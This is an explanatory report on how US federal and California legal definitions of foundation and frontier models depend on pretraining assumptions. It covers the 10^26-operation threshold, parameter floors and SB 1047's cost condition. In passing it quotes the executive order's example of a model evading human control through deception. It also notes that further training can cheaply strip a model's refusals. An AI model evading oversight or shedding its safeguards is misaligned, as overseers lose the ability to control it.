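# Pretraining assumptions in US federal and state definitions of foundation and frontier models

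## How large language models are trained and what a legal definition can fix on

Foundation models are AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, from answering questions to writing software. The most capable are usually called frontier models. US rules for these models begin by defining which models they cover. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set out an early federal definition, California and New York followed with definitions in state law, and federal and state revisions were under way in December 2026.

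These definitions date from a time when developers made nearly all leading models by training a large neural network first on an enormous body of text and then on smaller, more specific material. Some of their wording describes that process, and some sets numerical thresholds that may mean little without it. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how models are trained.

### From raw text to a working system

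A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages, though they overlap in practice. Developers collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. They then pretrain the model, which is the first stage of training and usually the largest.

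In pretraining, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, computes an error (the "loss"), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This is called self-supervision because the correct answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label the data. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some capacity for reasoning, because these help it predict text. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which continues text fluently but is not yet a useful assistant.

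Further training closes that gap. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn higher rewards more likely. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check that code runs or a calculation is correct. The model therefore generates much of the data it learns from in reinforcement learning, whereas people wrote most of the pretraining text, and this difference matters for legal wording.

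Running a model after training is called inference. The parameters normally stay fixed, but every token the model produces requires more arithmetic, and the total is its inference compute. Reasoning systems use a lot of it because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model's test score therefore depends partly on how much inference compute the tester allows, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains.

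Developers can also use knowledge distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher, but it can give a model much of a larger model's ability at a low training cost. A rule based only on training cost could therefore miss such a model.

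### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of six. The estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the passage, but this is usually small. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% below the detailed count of 4.06 ×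 10^25.

US definitions repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 operations. Working out what size of model that implies requires an assumption about how many tokens the developer uses for each parameter, usually 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this ratio to work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, who fitted a curve to more than 400 models and then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes 6 × 20 × parameters², or 120 × parameters². Setting this equal to 10^26 gives about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

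The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a convention for choosing the mix of model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. The best ratio also depends on the data, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports one of around 10 to 12. Developers have a good commercial reason to go far above 20, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run for millions of users. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collects the published figures for 257 base models. The median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for ordinary models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those of 10 to 100 billion.

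The same 10^26 operations can therefore buy quite different models:

| Training tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.2 trillion | 13.5 trillion |
| 20 | 900 billion | 18 trillion |
| 210 | 280 billion | 59 trillion |

A rule that counts parameters and a rule that counts training operations may rank the same two models differently. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, which took about 95 times as much computing as a model of the same size would need at the conventional ratio of tokens to parameters.

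The word "parameters" is also ambiguous. Many current models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for any given token. The formula uses only the active parameters, but a legal text that refers to the number of parameters in a model would more naturally mean all of them.

### Architecture and training recipe

Talk of AI "built differently" often conflates a model's architecture with its training recipe. The architecture is the structure of the network, including how its parameters are arranged and what passes between them. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture that uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of its input. The training recipe is the sequence of steps that sets the parameters, whatever the architecture. None of the definitions in the executive order, the California laws or the New York law names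 the transformer, so a new architecture does not by itself take a model outside them, though a new training recipe might.

Huang and colleagues tested a change of the first sort. In a standard transformer, the state that the top layer computes for one token does not feed into the bottom layer for the next token. They added that connection but otherwise trained the models conventionally, to predict the next token on a large, mixed collection of text. Any phrase about broad data or self-supervision therefore fits the altered models as well as the ordinary ones.

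The change did, however, mean that each training token required about 1.2 times as many operations, so the short formula would undercount. Yet with enough data, the altered models reached the same loss as a standard transformer of equal size using up to 48% less compute. These models were small, with at most 778 million parameters, and the reduction may not carry over to frontier models. If a similar reduction did, a developer could match a model above a compute threshold while staying below it, without changing the training recipe.

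By contrast, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned without any human games. Its network suggested moves, a search procedure improved on them by exploring where they might lead, and the improved moves became the training examples for the next round. This method uses no broad data or pretraining on text, and it does not depend on a particular kind of network.

Generating training examples by search also complicates the usual way of counting training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move by search takes about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move takes about 10^11. Counting only the training step would therefore miss more than 99% of the work. They would include the search in training compute because the examples depend on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model. That seems sensible, but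 a law that gives only a number of operations does not settle whether the search counts.

### Method, scale and capability

A legal definition of a powerful model can refer to the method used to make it, a measure of scale, or the model's capabilities. The executive order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", reproduced in the *Glossary* of NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, includes all three. The method element is that the model "generally uses self-supervision". The scale element is that it has "at least tens of billions of parameters", though operations and dollars are also common units. The capability element is that it can perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security.

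A method element states its assumption about technology openly. Capability elements assume the least about technology, since a system that can find and exploit software flaws can do so however it learned to. Their drawback is that a developer can measure abilities only once there is a model to test, whereas it can estimate training compute while still budgeting. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, point out that this limits the duties a law can attach, because it is hard to demand care over training data from a company that finds out after deployment that the law applies to it. Regulators also need a measure that outsiders can check, and there is more agreement about how to count operations than about how to test for danger.

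Scale elements also rest on assumptions about how models are trained, even though a number of operations does not specify the data, objective or network. Lawmakers use the number because it has tracked ability, and that relationship was observed in models made in a particular way. Heim and Koessler (2024), who defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, write that compute is directly related to capability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". The evidence comes from scaling laws, which describe how loss falls regularly as developers pretrain with more compute. The argument also requires that lower loss bring greater ability and that greater ability bring greater risk, and Heim and Koessler regard each link as imperfect. They allow that the whole relationship could weaken if a different paradigm replaced deep learning or if pretraining came to matter less,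 although they expect any such shift to be gradual.

A scale element can therefore assume a training recipe without naming one. If two developers follow similar recipes, the one that uses ten times the compute will very probably have the stronger model. Training compute is a much less reliable guide to which model is stronger if one developer distils from a teacher model or relies on heavy compute at inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the existing threshold regimes all count training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) uses pretraining compute as its example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong.

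Some researchers propose a more limited use for training compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler would use them only as a first filter, an inexpensive way to decide which models should then be tested for ability. Erben and colleagues suggest using them to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, rather than models that reach a fixed level of ability. Both proposals are easier to defend, but they still work only if the most advanced models are generally the ones that took the most computing to train.

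### Definitions as gateways

The choice of elements matters because duties that depend on the defined term do not apply to a model outside the definition, however dangerous it may be, though other laws may still apply. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes compute thresholds as a way to match the models a policy covers to the policy's purpose. A threshold can cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to keep the power to replace the metric as well as update its value. They also discuss thresholds based on a company's headcount or a model's number of users, which describe the business or its market and rely on few assumptions about how the technology works.

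How a definition joins its elements can matter as much as which elements it contains. If they are joined by "and", a model must satisfy all of them, so adding an element can only narrow coverage. Suppose a definition requires broad training data, tens of billions of parameters and dangerous ability. A system with a trillion parameters that learned to break into computer networks purely by practising on simulated ones would easily meet the second and third conditions. It would arguably fail the first, which would be enough to exclude it even though it met the capability condition, the part of the definition that seemed most durable.

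Joining criteria with "or" broadens a definition, because a model can qualify by meeting any one of them. The European Union's AI Act is structured somewhat like this. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, but the regulator can also consider other criteria, including test results and the number of business users.

Joined conditions can also be hard to see, because one defined term may contain another. If a law defines a frontier model as a foundation model above a certain amount of compute, that definition states the compute threshold, but the model must also meet the conditions for being a foundation model, which are in a separate clause.

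## October 2023: the "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, contained two different tests for powerful AI models, and a model could meet either one without meeting the other. Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model" by its training, size and abilities. Section 4.2(b) determined which models companies had to report to the Commerce Department, based almost entirely on the number of operations used to train them.

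### From a Stanford report to section 3(k)

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Their examples included the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. The report's abstract describes models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks, without mentioning self-supervision. The full definition mentions it only in a parenthesis, describing models "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that are adaptable to a wide range of downstream tasks. *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) repeated this definition two months later.

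The parenthesis fits what Bommasani and Liang wrote about choosing the name. The Stanford group rejected "self-supervised model" as too specific to the training objective, "large language model" as too narrow, and "pretrained model" because it suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. They chose "foundation" because it describes the model's function, which is to serve as an unfinished base that others build on. They also noted that foundation models already existed for images, code, proteins and molecules. The concept therefore did not depend on self-supervision, although that was the usual way to make such a model in 2021. Usage has since become somewhat stricter. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, lists self-supervision with broad data and adaptability as the features that set foundation models apart from earlier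 ones.

The White House's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), kept the outline of the Stanford definition but changed most of its parts.

| Stanford definition (2021) | Section 3(k) (2023) | Kind of element |
|---|---|---|
| "trained on broad data" | "trained on broad data" | Method |
| "(generally using self-supervision at scale)" | "generally uses self-supervision" | Method |
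| "at scale", with no figure | "at least tens of billions of parameters" | Scale |
| adaptable to "a wide range of downstream tasks" | "applicable across a wide range of contexts" | Capability |
| No equivalent | "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health | Capability |

### Broad data and self-supervision

The order kept only the phrase "trained on broad data" unchanged, and does not define it. Breadth could refer to subjects, sources or types of data. The ambiguity hardly matters for a model pretrained on much of the internet, but the phrase does exclude some models. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, reads it as a real limit. A model trained only on protein sequences would presumably not qualify, even though Bommasani and Liang counted protein models as foundation models.

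The phrase "broad data" is also hard to apply to systems that learn from their own attempts. AlphaGo Zero generated only games of Go, so its data were narrow on any reading. A system that practised on thousands of unrelated simulated tasks would generate much more varied experience, and it could be argued either way whether that counts as broad data.

"Generally uses self-supervision" is harder to interpret. It may mean that models of this kind usually use self-supervision, so one that does not could still qualify, or that most of each model's training must be self-supervised. The phrase's Stanford origin supports the first reading. The second fits the order's grammar better, because "generally uses" has a single model as its subject and appears in a list whose other items are plainly requirements. The first reading would also give the phrase no legal effect, and courts try to avoid interpretations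 that leave words without effect.

Commerce's later draft of a reporting rule, in the Federal Register (2024), strengthened the case for reading self-supervision as a condition. It split the definition into lettered items and listed self-supervision separately, between broad data and the number of parameters. The EU AI Act's definition of general-purpose models, as quoted by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues in a collection of commentaries for Aspen Digital, is looser. It introduces self-supervision at scale with the words "including where", which makes the method an example.

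No court or agency ever had to choose between the two readings. The text alone seems to slightly favor reading "generally uses self-supervision" as a condition, though "generally" makes it a soft one. The phrase also leaves open what to measure. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 15 trillion tokens and then uses more operations for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The model generally uses self-supervision if we measure the amount of data, but not if we measure the number of operations.

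### The parameter floor

The order set a minimum of "at least tens of billions of parameters", where Stanford's definition had said only "at scale". NTIA acknowledged that AI researchers use the term "foundation model" without a minimum size. The order's minimum is also imprecise, since "tens" suggests at least 20 billion but a regulator might have accepted 12 billion.

Mixture-of-experts models raise a larger problem because their total and active parameter counts can fall on opposite sides of the order's minimum of "tens of billions." OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, has about 117 billion parameters in total, well above the minimum, but only about 5 billion are active for any one token.

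The text suggests counting total parameters, not just active ones. Section 3(k) uses the verb "contains", and section 3(u) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter "within an AI model" that helps determine the model's outputs. Parameters that are idle for one token help determine the output for others. Nothing in the wording supports counting only active parameters, so the argument for doing so would have to rest on the purpose of the floor, which was presumably meant to pick out models that are expensive to train. Active parameters track training cost more closely than total parameters do.

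On either count, the floor reflects an assumption that dangerous ability requires a large network. Llama 3 8B falls outside the definition whatever it can do, as would a small model distilled from a much stronger one.

### Breadth and danger

Stanford's phrase about adaptation assumes that someone first builds a general model and others then adjust it for particular jobs. The order's phrase, "applicable across a wide range of contexts", does not. A system that became broadly useful in a single stage, or through practice alone, would satisfy it, so on this point the federal definition depends less on pretraining than its academic source does. The phrase still excludes specialized systems. A system that can only break into computer networks would probably fail both this element and the one on broad data.

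The last element concerns dangerous performance, and the order gives three examples:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many kinds of target;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

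The words "such as by" introduce the list, so other serious dangers could qualify. None of the examples depends on how a developer made the model. The weapons example depends on how much more non-experts can do with the model than without it, so whether a model meets it may change as other tools improve. NTIA described the evasion of human control as an "as-yet speculative" risk and judged that serious harm from it would probably require abilities beyond those of systems known at the time.

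A model also qualifies if someone could "easily" modify it to perform at this level, and safeguards do not exempt it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove the refusals, and modifying a finished model may cost only a few hundred dollars.

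A company could not apply this capability element, or any other, to a planned training run, so section 3(k) alone was not enough to determine who had to report.

### The reporting test in section 4.2(b)

Section 4.2(a) directed Commerce to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Companies had to describe their training plans, the security of the training process, who held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, which are organised attempts to find dangerous behaviour. The word "potential" allows the term to cover a model before anyone knows what it can do.

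Section 4.2(b) required Commerce to define the "technical conditions" that would trigger these duties and to keep them up to date. Until it did so, the default conditions required companies to report "any model" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained primarily on biological sequence data. A separate rule covered large computing clusters.

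The phrase "any model" does not mention broad data, self-supervision or a minimum number of parameters. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that, for general-purpose models, the number of operations was the sole test for reporting. This reading fits the text better than the alternative, because section 4.2(b) required compliance for every model above the threshold. The alternative relies on section 4.2(a), whose duties refer to dual-use foundation models, which could imply that a model also had to satisfy section 3(k).

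The order counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the rule by switching from floating-point numbers, the ordinary format for training, to integers. The order does not specify which stages of a model's development count toward the total.

### Why 10^26

Scharre reports that administration officials said they set the threshold to capture future systems and exclude existing ones. Leaked information put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. According to Scharre, the compute used for large models was doubling roughly every 10 months. At that rate, a fivefold gap would close in about 23 months. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, written about a year later, puts the most capable models at 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. Commerce stated in September 2024 that the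 threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models in use.

The order does not tie 10^26 to a measured level of danger. According to the Institute for Law & AI, at least part of the rationale is that a model of that size would go significantly beyond what people already understood, and its abilities would be hard to predict. That is a sensible reason to ask for information, but it depends on the assumption that the next unfamiliar model will come from a larger training run.

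The two tests also differed greatly in scale. At the conventional 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations to train, roughly 1/2,000 of the reporting threshold. Reaching 10^26 would require training it on more than 800 trillion tokens, or about 42,000 per parameter. Any conventionally pretrained model above the reporting threshold would therefore have far exceeded the parameter floor. Above that threshold, the floor could exclude only an unconventional system, such as a small network trained through an enormous amount of search or trial and error.

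### The exception for biological data

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. Tim Fist, also writing for CNAS, explains that the clause targeted narrow models, such as an AI system for finding therapeutic drugs that somebody could "run in reverse" to cause harm.

The clause adds a second threshold because the drafters evidently thought that a model could be worth monitoring at a thousandth of the scale if its training data were concentrated on a particular subject. The number of operations is therefore a guide to danger only among models with similar training data. The clause also makes the definition depend partly on training method again, because the kind of data determines which threshold applies.

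The order's reporting requirement also covers some models that section 3(k) excludes. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens of DNA sequence takes just over 10^23 operations by the usual formula, which is above the reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The developer would have had to report this model, even though it is not a dual-use foundation model under section 3(k) because it has narrow training data, too few parameters and a limited range of uses.

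The exception's boundaries were uncertain. If a developer mixed the same DNA data into a much larger body of ordinary text, the training data would no longer be "primarily" biological, and the threshold would return to 10^26. The exception also left out other kinds of risky scientific data. If the drug-finding system in Fist's example had learned from chemical structures, the lower threshold would not have applied to it.

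### Computing clusters

The cluster rule applied to hardware, whatever its owner was training. It covered machines in a single data centre, linked by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Fist estimates that this capacity would require about 50,000 of the best chips then available. Running at 30% of capacity, which he describes as typical, they could complete 10^26 operations in about 40 days. They would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in under an hour.

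The rule assumed that a large run takes place at one site and that training is the use of chips that matters. It made no assumption about data or training objectives. A July 2025 executive order on data centre permits, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, includes more uses of chips. It covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation.

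A conjunction also matters in a related provision on cloud computing. Until Commerce set its own conditions, US cloud companies would have had to report a foreign customer's training run only if it both exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of this size. Fist points out that a foreign developer could avoid the requirement and still train an equally powerful model by using a smaller cluster for longer.

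### What Commerce did with the definitions

Commerce first issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in the Federal Register that would require companies to notify it each quarter if they were conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. The bureau would then send those companies questions. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and computing clusters.

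The draft repeats the definition from section 3(k) almost word for word, but the definition seems to have little effect there. Although the introduction describes the requirements as intended for dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, the clause that triggers notification covers any AI model. The defined term appears again only in the list of topics for the bureau's questions, and that list is open-ended. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations with no self-supervision would have had to notify the bureau. It might then have argued that it had no dual-use foundation model to describe, but the bureau could still have asked about the system.

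The draft defined what counts as training more precisely than the order did. It covered any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and it named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. It also counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations. These rules suit many training recipes, but the draft left unclear whether a developer should add up the operations from successive stages of training or compare each stage with the threshold separately. The bureau dropped the requirement that a cluster's machines be in one data centre, raised the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second, and left biological models to a separate survey.

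The draft introduced one new assumption by defining model weights as parameters in the layers of a neural network. The order had defined them as parameters within an AI model of any kind. Since the trigger did not depend on weights, the change would have affected only the follow-up questions.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Commerce never completed the rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalised.

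In January 2025, a week before the change of administration, the Commerce Department used the same compute threshold for a much heavier restriction. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with exports of advanced chips, but it also created a control on model weights, classified as 4E091 (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). Exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials would presume denial, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Open-weight models were exempt, on the ground that the best of them were then less powerful than the best closed ones. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the 2023 order had already used a compute threshold as a proxy for capability.

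President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 required officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. The export rule was based on separate legislation, so revoking the order did not end it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

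An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restored the earlier licence requirements for chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce had formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule by 2 December, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). A threshold of 10^26 operations for model weights therefore remained in federal regulations for nearly two years after the order's revocation, though Commerce never enforced it.

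### Which test did the work

In practice, the operations count almost entirely determined which models were covered. It was the order's default trigger for reporting on general-purpose models, and the 2024 draft and the export rule also used it. The January 2024 survey is a partial exception, because Commerce described the recipients using the term "dual-use foundation model" and did not explain how it had identified them. There is no sign that any company escaped a duty because its model was not trained on broad data or with self-supervision.

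A system that learned to attack computer networks purely by simulated practice would probably fall outside section 3(k), but section 4.2(b) would still have required a report if the training took 2 × 10^26 operations. If the developer then reached the same ability with 10^25 operations, neither section would have covered the second system. The parts of the definition that concern training method do not affect reporting in either case. The second system would go unreported because the compute threshold is based on the assumption that ability tracks training compute.

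*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that frontier AI rules in several countries rest largely on a version of that assumption, namely that scaling up pretraining is the way to more advanced abilities. In the collection by Lenhart and colleagues, Ranjit Singh's entry on the order compares its use of compute to the use of fissile material as a marker of concern in nuclear controls. Compute is a weaker marker, because the amount needed for a given ability falls as methods improve, while a nuclear bomb always requires fissile material.

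The order let Commerce respond by choosing any set of technical conditions, so it could have changed the threshold or replaced the operations count altogether. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes an earlier case in which officials needed that freedom. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Officials had to raise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers improved, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years. In its 2024 draft, Commerce adjusted the cluster rule and clarified how to count operations, but it kept the 10^26 threshold.

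The section 3(k) definition mattered more as a model for later drafters than in the federal reporting scheme, where its training-method elements were harmless because the reporting trigger did not depend on them. Singh observes that its "dual-use" framing persisted in Commerce proposals and federal technical guidance after the order was revoked. California's SB 53 of September 2025 kept the broad-data requirement but dropped self-supervision, while Executive Order 14409 of 2026 returned to testing what models can do.

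## 2024: California's SB 1047 defines models by computing power and cost

Within months of the executive order, California lawmakers adopted its figure of 10^26 operations but not its definition of a dual-use foundation model. Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models, which it called "covered models", to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The legislature passed the bill in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so the definition never took effect. The drafts are still worth following because the drafters replaced a capability element in the definition with a cost threshold.

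### A route for models of similar performance

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to score about as well as such a model on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare leading models. A further clause added models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had "similar general capability". Under this wording, a sufficiently capable model would have qualified regardless of how it was trained or how much the training cost.

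By late March the drafters had tightened the second route. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as it stood on 16 April, covered a model trained with enough computing power that it could be expected to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The year fixed the standard of comparison. As training methods improve, a developer might reach the same ability with 5 × 10^25 operations, and later with 10^25. The bill would have covered both models, although a threshold based only on the number of operations would have excluded them.

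The revised wording still partly reflected the assumption that ability comes from training compute. If a developer had distilled a small model from a much stronger one and the small model had reached the required scores, the developer could have argued that the ability came from the teacher model and not from the "quantity of computing power" used in training. A regulator could have answered that the quantity was evidently large enough, given the method. The February wording would have avoided this dispute.

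The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, explains that the performance route was added because of concerns that more efficient training would soon make the operations count inadequate. The committee nevertheless found the route unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The bill named no tests or scores. Timing added to the problem, since the duties began before training, when there were no results to measure. Wiener acknowledged to the committee that compute predicts average performance better than performance on any one task.

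The early drafts also exempted some models based on capability. Before training, a developer could certify that a model would have no hazardous capability, for instance because it would score below an existing model that plainly had none. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed abolishing the exemption. The committee went beyond the Chamber's objection, reasoning that the bill assumed advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so it made little sense to exempt some of them.

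### June 2024: a price takes the place of performance

On 5 June, the California Legislature amended the bill to delete the performance route and to require that the computing power cost more than $100 million, in addition to meeting the operations count. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* links both changes to critics' fears that the performance route would cover smaller models over time. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes Wiener describing a similar aim: "We're not looking to cover startups".

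The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the new definition "severely weakens" the bill. The change did narrow the definition, since the drafters had removed an alternative way for a model to qualify and added a further requirement. It probably had no immediate effect, because the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations. It would have excluded models later, once developers could reach the same ability with less computing or buy the same computing for less money.

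| Version (2024) | Newly trained models | Other ways to be covered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | More than 10^26 operations "in 2024" | Similar expected benchmark performance, or similar general capability |
| 16 April | More than 10^26 operations | Enough computing power to expect the performance of a 10^26 model of 2024 |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | No separate route |
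| 18 June, committee proposal | Same | Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Final text | Same | Same, and the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million |

### The final definition

The text that the California Legislature sent to the governor gave two ways for a model to be covered before 2027:

- its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and that computing power cost more than $100 million;
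- a developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and that computing power cost more than $10 million.

This definition does not specify a training method. It does not mention broad data, self-supervision or a range of uses, and it sets no minimum number of parameters. The earlier definitions used the term "foundation model" only to identify the relevant benchmarks, and the term disappeared along with the option of qualifying by performance. The underlying definition of artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, does not require a neural network.

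The bill would therefore have covered a system that learned to break into computer networks purely through simulated practice, as long as its training exceeded both the computing and cost thresholds. Section 3(k) of the executive order probably excluded such a system. However, SB 1047's simpler definition left out the order's lower threshold for biological models.

The bill required the developer of a covered model to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. The results of this assessment did not affect whether a model was covered.

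### What the cost condition measures

The cost of a training run depends on how many operations it takes, how many useful operations a chip completes per second, and what an hour on that chip costs:

cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For illustration, suppose that a chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, which satisfies the condition. If the price falls by 28%, to $1.44 an hour, the cost drops to $100 million and the same run no longer counts. Below that price, the dollar figure sets the real threshold:

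| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed to satisfy both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

A chip that does twice the useful work at the same $2 an hour also brings the cost down to $69 million. The model's abilities are the same in all of these cases. General inflation would also have narrowed the definition, because the bill raised the $100 million threshold each year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index.

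The cost condition has a reasonable defence. The drafters wanted to spare small companies, many of which could afford 10^26 operations once they became cheap. The Assembly committee also thought that models of that size might prove "completely harmless" five years later and not be worth testing rigorously. But the condition would have exempted these models whether or not they proved harmless. It makes sense as a safety measure only if the models that most need oversight stay expensive to train. New York's legislature adopted a similar condition the following year.

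The bill also assumed that a developer could know the price in advance. It called for the "average market price" of cloud computing at the start of training, as "reasonably assessed by the developer". Fixing the date prevents a model's coverage from changing as prices move, but it does not settle which market to use. A company that trains on chips it designed itself pays no rental price, and a new kind of hardware may have no rental market at all. Long-term contracts can also cost much less per hour than short rentals, so two honest developers could reach different answers for the same run.

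### One training run and one base model

The phrase "start of training" implies a run with a beginning, and the main duties applied "before beginning to initially train" a covered model. These terms suit a company that plans a large pretraining run and then carries it out. They are harder to apply to a company that keeps training one system for years as new data arrive. Such a company may not know at the outset that the total will pass 10^26 operations, and it could reasonably wonder whether to price operations in the third year at the rate that applied in the first.

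The definition has a larger gap when two companies split the training. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and another adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. If a single company had done both stages, the natural reading would be to add them together. Here, the first company never trained a covered model. The second did not perform the initial training, and it does not qualify through the fine-tuning route because that route requires the starting model to be covered already. The finished model arguably meets the definition, but it is hard to say who its developer is.

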